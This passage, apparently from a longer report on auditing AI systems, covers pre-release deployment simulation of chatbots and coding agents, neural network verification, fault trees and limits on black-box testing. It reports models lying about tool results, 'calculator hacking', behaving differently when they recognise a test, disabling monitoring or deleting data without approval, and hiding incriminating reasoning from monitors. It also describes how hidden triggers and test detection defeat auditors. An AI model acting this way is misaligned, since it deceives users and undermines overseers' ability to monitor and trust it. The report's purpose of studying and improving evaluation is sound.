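Importance sampling does not need the scores to follow a line, but it works only if the tester makes every important kind of failure more common. Extrapolation from activations fails if the parts it treats as independent are correlated in the rare cases. An auditor who is unwilling to make these assumptions can still use the 3/m rule. If a test of 1,000 random queries includes none in the neglected language, the auditor can be 95% confident that such queries make up less than 0.3% of use. That still allows up to 300 in 100,000 queries. A developer who replays past conversations through a new model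 faces the same limit. Someone who plants a fault on purpose can make it provably infeasible to find with queries.

A rare failure rate is much easier to estimate if an auditor suspects a particular cause. The regulator could write 1,000 requests in the neglected language, measure how often the model complies, and multiply by the language's share of real queries. This requires records of real use, but not a complete copy of the system. The 3/m rule is then needed only for causes that nobody has thought of.

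Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose changing the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting deployment failures from the test set. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training for an accurate forecast can also make a model more dangerous. When they left out a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, the model became safer and more predictable. But the new passwords were tested with the same kinds of attack used in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the forecast would be accurate for a new kind.

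## Simulating a deployment before release

Before releasing a new chatbot, a developer has the whole model and can run any test on it, but has to guess the conditions in which people will use it, including the distribution of inputs.

A tester can assume that next month's inputs will resemble last month's. The lender could run last year's applications through a new credit model before switching to it, and count the bad decisions. In June 2026, OpenAI published a version of this method for chatbots, called Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took people's conversations with an older model and had a newer model write the next reply. They then compared their forecasts with the newer model's behaviour after release, and reran the simulation with one part changed to see where the errors came from. The results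 are a rare direct measurement of how closely a tester has to copy the setting.

### The five steps

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
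4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions by which a grading model will recognise each one, and counts how often each occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it cannot show how the user would react or what the model would say next. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found that this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

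The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, other companies' applications built on the models, and any conversation with an attached file. A grading model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

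### Forecasts and outcomes

The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict if a fault would become more or less common. They compared it with "Challenging Prompts", a set of tests that OpenAI already used in launch decisions, which consisted of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The tests covered nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

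Three of the tests' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on that test, so the test could not predict a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 and the tests in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the tests in 16.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, which generally fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

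| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive prediction is in the first row. Lying about tools (misstating or inventing their results) became three times as common, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The worst prediction, in the last row, was off by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search.

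A developer can also make a forecast without running a simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. This assumption would also have had a median error of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4, based on the rates that Williams and colleagues list for all 20 categories.

### The registered predictions

Before looking at any data from GPT-5.4's release, the researchers publicly registered their prediction that the simulation would beat this no-change assumption. They scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the number of faults later observed. The simulation failed this test, scoring better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66; passing required p < 0.05). Its combined shortfall on fabricated facts and calculator hacking was larger than its total advantage in those 11 categories.

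They also registered the prediction that the simulation would beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts. It did so in 6 of 9 categories and passed the test (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before the release had not passed (p = 0.13). The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes, and these passed (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, they found an error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts too weak, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047.

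The simulation did better in the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the no-change assumption in eight of them. But in these categories assuming no change was bound to be wrong, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories they will be. The result matters mainly to a developer who cares much more about missing a large increase than about small errors elsewhere.

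The third registered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence that the audit is this sensitive is that it found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, when the researchers later simulated that release. This was a retrospective test on one fairly common fault, and the researchers call it limited evidence.

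### Old conversations and an imperfect environment

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could have gone wrong because GPT-5.2's users held different conversations, or because the simulated environment differed from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own users' conversations, once they had them. This gives three rates for each fault:

- A: GPT-5.4 in the simulation, with conversations from GPT-5.2's users (the forecast)
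- B: GPT-5.4 in the simulation, with conversations from its own users
- C: GPT-5.4 in real use

The total error, C/A, is the product of B/A and C/B. A and B differ only in the conversations, and B and C differ only in the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

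Most of the largest errors followed this pattern. Replaying conversations with an older model caused limited error, even though some were about three months old when GPT-5.4 came out. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the product's. They have since fixed this. A more lasting difficulty is that tools depend on the outside world. For example, a web search repeated a month later returns different pages. Calculator hacking is a misuse of a tool, so it may be especially sensitive to how the simulation supplies that tool.

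Changes in the conversations still mattered somewhat. The rate of a fault often varied more from week to week during one model's release than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions in those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

Even the removal of personal details from conversations may have distorted a forecast. The simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) showed a rise in fabricated facts, and OpenAI suspected that the removal was producing false alarms. Perhaps a grader marks a name in the reply as fabricated when the name has been removed from the conversation.

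OpenAI has since tried to cancel out the environment's effect by comparing one simulation with another. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it ran GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol on the same conversations and forecast the change between them. The forecast ratio is still right if the simulation halves the rate of a fault for both models, but not if the environment affects one model more than the other. The simulation's median error, measured by running GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations, was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is limited reassurance because the earlier simulation of GPT-5.4 also showed hardly any.

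The fifth step can easily fail in practice. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates.

### Simulated tools

The environment matters even more for agents. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files, running programs and contacting other systems. The developer usually cannot restore all of those systems to their earlier state. It also cannot safely run an untested model on the live systems, because the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict.

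Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They used only sessions for which they had the complete code, and replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.4. They then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions in random order and asked it to pick the real one.

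With no extra information, the simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of the original session, so that it could repeat a real response when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

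Each kind of help tested improved realism on its own. With all of them combined, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Given the code and enough examples, the simulator could invent plausible responses without a copy of every system the agent touched.

Simulated sessions could look real and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. The researchers checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and OpenAI describes the resulting rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. A later simulation, of GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use of the model. By then, a newer judge picked the simulated session as real only 42% of the time, so realism has to be measured again for each release.

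### Evaluation awareness

A simulation made from real conversations should also contain fewer signs that it is a test. This matters because models may act differently when tested. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using replies by GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and used monitoring models to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for two kinds of remark:

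| Measure | Real conversations | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The ordinary tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception or cheating. They were easy to recognise by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

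The simulation's rates are close to the real ones on the first measure and somewhat lower on the other two. These results apply to chat, and a later simulation of coding agents did less well. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation.

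In the same simulation, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. The fall was 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so openly expressed awareness does not explain Astra's better result. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. The monitor could therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would explain some of the fall.

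### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside auditors rarely have a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could serve as a substitute. WildChat's users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

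Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. An outsider could therefore learn roughly how common a fault is from conversations that are two or three years old. Comparing models was harder. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

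The public data worked less well for newer uses. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme cases probably inflate that figure, since the average error for all the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat still revealed calculator hacking by GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use, so old conversations can reveal a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

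Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. In the main study, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 2.5 when the grader had the reasoning and 3.1 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by fault, and Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as a certainty.

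An auditor at another company could not assume the same accuracy. OpenAI ran the WildChat conversations through its own full safety software, and it could calculate the 2.44 only by comparing the results with its private logs. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two closely matched for the 11 models they shared. But they had no real-world rates for the other developers' models, and they note that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up.

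### Rare failures and new uses

OpenAI says that, even with private data, its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. More conversations would lower this limit, but for catastrophic failures a developer still needs to attack the model deliberately and use the methods for rare failures described above.

The forecasts also may not hold for the conversations that Williams and colleagues left out. People who attach files or use a company account may ask for different things, and other companies' applications give the model different instructions and tools.

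The check after release also does not test the grader, because the same grading model, with the same instructions, measures both the forecast and the real rate. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate.

The most basic limit is that old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. The four models in the study were similar and served the same product. A model that can do something quite new will attract requests that earlier users had no reason to make, and a larger sample of old conversations will not contain them. The lender would have the same problem if it replayed the branch's old applications to forecast how the model would treat applicants who use the app for freelance workers.

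## Proving bounds on a simplified description

An auditor who has a model's weights can sometimes calculate a limit on what the model can output for every input in a stated range, including inputs that tests and replayed conversations miss. The calculation uses an abstraction, a description that deliberately omits detail but keeps what is needed to answer the auditor's question. An abstraction used in a proof may make the system look worse than it is but never better, whereas a surrogate, which also omits detail, can do either.

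Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977. The analyst runs a program on a set that is certain to contain every value that could occur, rather than on one exact value. The set is called an "over-approximation" because it usually also contains values that can't occur. As Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation*, an abstraction is sound if no conclusion drawn from it is wrong about the real program. Checking a sound abstraction can therefore raise false alarms, but it can't miss a fault that the program has.

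No automatic tool can answer every question about every program. According to Cousot, every tool must run forever, miss faults or raise false alarms on some programs. For a neural network of fixed size, a tool could in principle always find the right answer, but the search can take far too long.

### A small network by hand

Many neural networks are built from sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with 0. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

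y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The output is the distance between the two inputs. For 0.9 and 0.4 it is 0.5 + 0, or 0.5. The true maximum is 1, reached when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of abstract interpretation, replaces each number with the range it must lie in:

1. x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and so does x2 − x1.
2. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 1.
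3. The sum lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but higher than necessary. To reach it, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 would both have to equal 1, which is impossible because one is the negative of the other. The intervals record the range of each difference but not this relationship between them.

Whether this matters depends on the requirement. If the output must never exceed 2.5, the intervals prove that the network complies. If the limit is 1.5, they raise a false alarm. If it is 0.8, the alarm is real, since the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of 1. An auditor who looked only at the intervals could not tell the two alarms apart. Trying some inputs would soon confirm the real one, but could never prove that the output always stays within 1.5.

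The auditor can get a better bound by splitting the problem into cases. If x1 ≥ x2, then x2 − x1 is at most 0, so the second ReLU is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first ReLU is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Verifiers, the programs that do these calculations, therefore split only where necessary.

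Another method keeps the connection between the two differences by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which gives the exact maximum without any splitting. In larger networks the lines rarely fit this well, and the best verifiers combine them with splitting.

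### What verifiers can prove

An annual competition measures how far these methods reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 verifiers on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier has to prove the property, or refute it by finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, which together make up 94% of the questions. These are its results on five of the 24 sets:

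| Networks | Weights | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | about 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
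| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and advise one of them whether to turn. One property requires that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must advise a turn. When researchers first tried to verify such properties, the checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 checks within the 116-second limit.

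The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to prove bounds on it. VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. The type of network and the choice of questions both matter. The team that set the transformer questions had removed those that a simple method could prove, so the 62% success rate applies only to the harder ones.

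Most of the image questions are also narrow. Each concerns whether the label of one picture could change if every pixel changed by up to, say, 1/255 of its full range. A proof covers a huge number of near-copies of that picture but no other picture. The collision avoidance properties are broader because they cover wide ranges of all five inputs. A lender's model with twenty inputs is closer to the collision avoidance case, if the model is small.

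The regulator's surrogate missed the deduction for self-employed women over 60, but a proof covering the whole range of applicants would have to account for it. To prove that the model treats men and women alike, a verifier has to compare two runs of the same network, one for each sex. The competition's old format for properties could not express this comparison, but the version introduced in 2026 can.

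Even a partial proof limits the risk if the regulator knows the input distribution. Suppose a verifier proves equal treatment for employees with incomes between €20,000 and €80,000, who make up 90% of applicants. Unequal treatment can then affect at most the remaining 10%.

A developer can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. Kaulen trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One classifier, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would be labelled correctly despite any such change. Another of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%.

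### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 had at least one incorrect result, which can mean reporting a violation without giving a valid example. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second, settling 3,108 questions with no incorrect results.

False proofs are harder to detect than false alarms, because the organisers count a proof as wrong only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those proofs may be correct, but the team that set the questions had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, and it warns that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT had ten incorrect results on other sets. The organisers include some questions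 with known answers or hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs of their own results.

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so an output very close to the limit may cross it in practice. An auditor can leave a margin or use a verifier that accounts for rounding.

Guarantees for language models are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, and tests whether a tiny change to the numbers that represent a text could change the next token. For one size of change, the method gave a guarantee for 40% of 50 texts. The calculation depends on a safety margin that the researchers checked by sampling. A smaller margin raised the share to 54% but produced some false guarantees, so the researchers preferred the larger one. They found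 no false guarantees with the larger margin in 450 test cases across two models, but sampling can't rule them out, so this is not a full proof. Even a full proof would cover only the next token, which could stay the same and still begin a harmful answer.

### Why "harmless" is hard to state

A verifier needs a precise description of the permitted inputs and outputs, such as "the score does not change when only the applicant's sex changes." "The chatbot's answer is harmless" is not precise enough, because harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it. The same list of lethal drug doses may help a nurse prevent an accident and help someone else cause a death.

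A developer could substitute a precise rule, such as one that forbids certain words in the answer. But a chatbot can give the same dangerous instructions in other words, and a doctor may need to use the forbidden ones. The developer could instead use a second model to label answers as harmful or harmless. A proof would then show only that the second model labels every answer harmless, and some of those labels could be wrong.

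The safeNLP questions show how much a safety requirement can change when it becomes a formal property. Their designers wanted to verify classifiers that recognise when a user is asking for risky medical advice or asking whether they are talking to a machine. They took a sentence of the relevant kind, generated rewordings of it, and used a language model to turn each one into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing these points. The property requires the classifier to give every point in the box the same class as the original sentence.

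α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of these properties. Some of the refutations may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs are limited in the other direction, since a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. They also cover only the small classifier. They do not show that the language model places sentences with the same meaning close together, or that the chatbot gives a good answer once the classifier has recognised the question.

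### Fault trees and joint failure

A fault tree is a simplified description of a whole system. The analyst puts the harm at the top and the failures that could cause it below, then marks whether any one failure is enough or several must happen together. The tree includes only whether each component fails, not how it works.

If any one failure is enough to cause harm, the probability of harm is at most the sum of the failures' probabilities. Suppose the lender's fraud filter wrongly rejects 0.5% of creditworthy applicants and its model wrongly rejects 1.5%. Together they turn away at most 2% of these applicants, whether or not they tend to reject the same people.

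Failures that must happen together are harder to assess. Suppose a chatbot has two safeguards, one that checks requests and one that checks answers, and each misses 1 harmful case in 100. Then

P(both miss) = P(the first misses) × P(the second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 case in 100. If they fail independently, together they let through 1 case in 10,000. If they always miss the same cases, they let through 1 in 100. An auditor who knows only the two separate rates can guarantee only that the joint rate is no higher than 1 in 100, the same bound a single safeguard would give.

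The interval calculation for the small network ignored a connection between two parts, which made its bound too high. Multiplying the two miss rates also ignores a connection, but it can give a figure that is far too low. A fault tree that multiplies probabilities is therefore sound only if somebody has established that the failures are independent.

Developing two safeguards separately does not establish that their mistakes are independent, because some cases may be hard for both. Suppose 2% of harmful requests are in a rare dialect, and each safeguard misses half of these and nothing else. Each still misses 1 in 100 harmful requests overall. Even if their mistakes on the dialect are unrelated, both miss a quarter of those requests, or 1 harmful request in 200. That is 50 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 that the auditor would get by multiplying the two miss rates. Software engineers have studied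 this problem since at least 1985, when Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a theory of such "coincident errors" for software that exists in several versions.

People who check a model's output can also fail to catch its errors, like the doctors who corrected little, if any, of the racial disparity in the health score.

The auditor can measure joint failure directly by sending the same cases through both safeguards, but this takes many more tests. By the 3/m rule, about 300 harmful requests without a miss would show that one safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 100. Showing that both together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a joint miss. Testing the safeguards separately takes only about 600 requests, but the auditor then has to assume that they fail independently.

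A fault tree can also omit a cause. Interval arithmetic works through every operation in the network, but an analyst draws a fault tree from what people know about the system. If nobody knows that the fraud filter rejects foreign phone numbers, the tree will omit that cause, and the calculation will still look complete.

### Audits of separate components

A deployed chatbot may combine one company's language model with another's filters, a customer's database and a user's saved preferences. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) surveyed published audits of language models and the products built on them. They found that most audits either examine the model or one component while leaving the rest unchanged, or treat the finished product as a black box. They argue that audits of components miss effects that arise only in combination, while audits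 of finished products may detect such an effect without finding its cause.

The main example is an invented workplace chatbot for mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late, and an outside company's classifier labels the situation a crisis. The chatbot's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. As a result, a moment of stress is treated as a high-priority case, and a formal report is put on file.

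Each component could pass its own audit. The database found relevant messages, and the language model wrote a suitable reply to the crisis described in its instructions. The classifier might do well on single messages and wrongly predict a crisis only when the database adds others. An auditor who tested the whole chatbot might notice the unnecessary report but not know which company should fix the problem. If no test message triggered a crisis prediction, the auditor would never see the later steps.

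Neumann and Singh give good reasons to expect a gap, but they do not estimate its size. They did not audit any system or count the faults that earlier audits had missed. The calculator hacking that OpenAI's simulation largely missed is some evidence that a model's surroundings can matter a great deal.

Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical. Software engineers sometimes avoid this by writing a contract for each component, which states the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. The lender's fraud filter might guarantee that it passes on only applications with incomes between €0 and €1 million. A verifier could then prove a property of the model for that range, and the property would hold for the filter and model together. The verifier would not have to analyse the two as one system, but someone would have to check that the filter meets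 its guarantee, and repeat the check whenever the lender changes the filter.

Contracts work best when the components and their order are fixed. Neumann and Singh point out that an AI agent may look for a tool in the middle of a task and choose one that its developer has never seen. The developer can't write a contract for that tool in advance. Restricting the agent to tools that already have contracts avoids this problem but makes the agent less useful.

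## Hidden conditions and manipulated answers

A system can pass every test and still cause harm in circumstances that are rare in tests but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that was hardly tested in snow but is used in a snowy region. The paper proves limits on how well an auditor with black-box access can estimate the risk of such a system. These limits are the strongest theoretical argument against judging a system by its answers alone, and they apply even if nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. An owner who wants to deceive the auditor can also recognise the auditor's queries or change the model after the audit.

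### Three limits on black-box testing

A test input meets the hidden condition with probability ε, and an input in real use meets it with probability δ. L is the difference that the condition makes to the average loss, a measure of harm between 0 and 1. When the condition is absent, the dangerous model behaves exactly like a safe one. Suppose an auditor runs m random tests and then estimates the average loss in real use. Srivastava proves that, for either the safe model or the dangerous one, the expected error is at least

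(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

For example, a chatbot might be harmless except in one circumstance, in which it always does harm, so L is 1. The circumstance arises in one test in 100,000 but in one real conversation in ten. After 10,000 random tests, the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023.

The proof compares this chatbot, whose risk is 0.1, with one that is always harmless, whose risk is 0. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 tests meets the condition. The two chatbots then give the same answers, so the auditor has to report the same figure for both and must be wrong by at least 0.05 for one of them. A slightly tighter version of the argument doubles the bound to 0.045. An auditor who ran no tests and always reported 0.05 would be wrong by 0.05 in either case, so the 10,000 tests barely help.

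The bound is high because ε is so much smaller than δ. If the auditor could draw the tests from real conversations, ε would also be 0.1, and there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 44 tests met the condition. Srivastava assumes the auditor has no such access, which is realistic before release, when no real conversations with the model exist. A language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also fits the assumption, because the hidden condition is then that no test is taking place.

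An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers faces a much weaker limit, (εL/4) × (1 − mε). In the example this is about 0.000002, some 10,000 times lower. In the proof, the condition is scattered over the possible inputs in a pattern that looks random, so each query has the same small chance of meeting it, however the auditor chooses it. Real users then also meet the condition with probability ε on average, so the hidden risk is only about 1 in 100,000. If users meet a condition far more often than testers do, it usually has a recognisable feature, such as snow or a neglected language, and an auditor who guesses the feature can test it directly.

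Cryptography can remove that feature. Srivastava's third result uses a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose every loan application carries a reference code, and the lender's model discriminates only when applying the function to the code gives the rest of the application. The lender's website holds the key and attaches a matching code to every real application, so δ is 1. A regulator who makes up applications and codes will practically never produce a match, even with as many queries as any computer could send.

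The result assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption. It also depends on two conditions that an auditor may be able to break. First, the regulator must be unable to compute the function. As Srivastava points out, anyone who could compute it could pick a code, work out the matching application and submit the pair. An auditor who found the function in the model's weights could do this. Second, the regulator must never see a genuine application with its code. Resubmitting one would trigger the hidden behaviour, and records of the lender's real decisions would show the effects.

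Srivastava also proves a positive result for auditors with white-box access. The auditor has a probe, a program that inspects the model and guesses whether the hidden condition is present. The theorem states how many samples the auditor needs to estimate the risk, depending on how often the probe is right. It assumes that a probe better than chance exists. The auditor also gets samples from real use, which the black-box auditors do not, so the result does not show that only access to a model's internals can solve the problem.

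With those samples, the auditor doesn't need the probe. If the auditor can recognise harm, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 740 random conversations from real use are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Srivastava's formula requires about 62,000 when the probe is right 90% of the time. The theorem's correction for the probe's mistakes is also faulty. For the chatbot in the example, it would give a risk of about 0.012 instead of 0.1, however many samples the auditor collected. A better correction would fix this, but the comparison still wouldn't separate the benefit of access to internals from the benefit of access to real inputs.

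Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such conditions.

### Owners who recognise the test

Volkswagen deliberately built a hidden condition into its diesel cars. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a joint announcement with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), software in cars from model years 2009 to 2015 detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States. The EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18, 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

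Here ε was 0 and δ was close to 1, so repeating the official test on every car would have revealed nothing. The authorities investigated because researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, had independently analysed the cars and raised questions about their emissions. When the authorities demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. Measuring emissions was enough to prompt an investigation, as long as the software did not detect an official test.

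An online service sees every query, so its owner may find it even easier to recognise an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam ads, and Meta avoided the cost of checking ads systematically.

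An owner who knows which queries belong to the audit can change the result with very few false answers. For each percentage point removed from the measured gap, the owner has to falsify at least 1% of the answers for the smaller group, which is two answers in an audit of 200 men and 200 women. The lender would need 245 false answers out of 7,000 to make its 12-point gap look like 5 points.

### Changing the model after the audit

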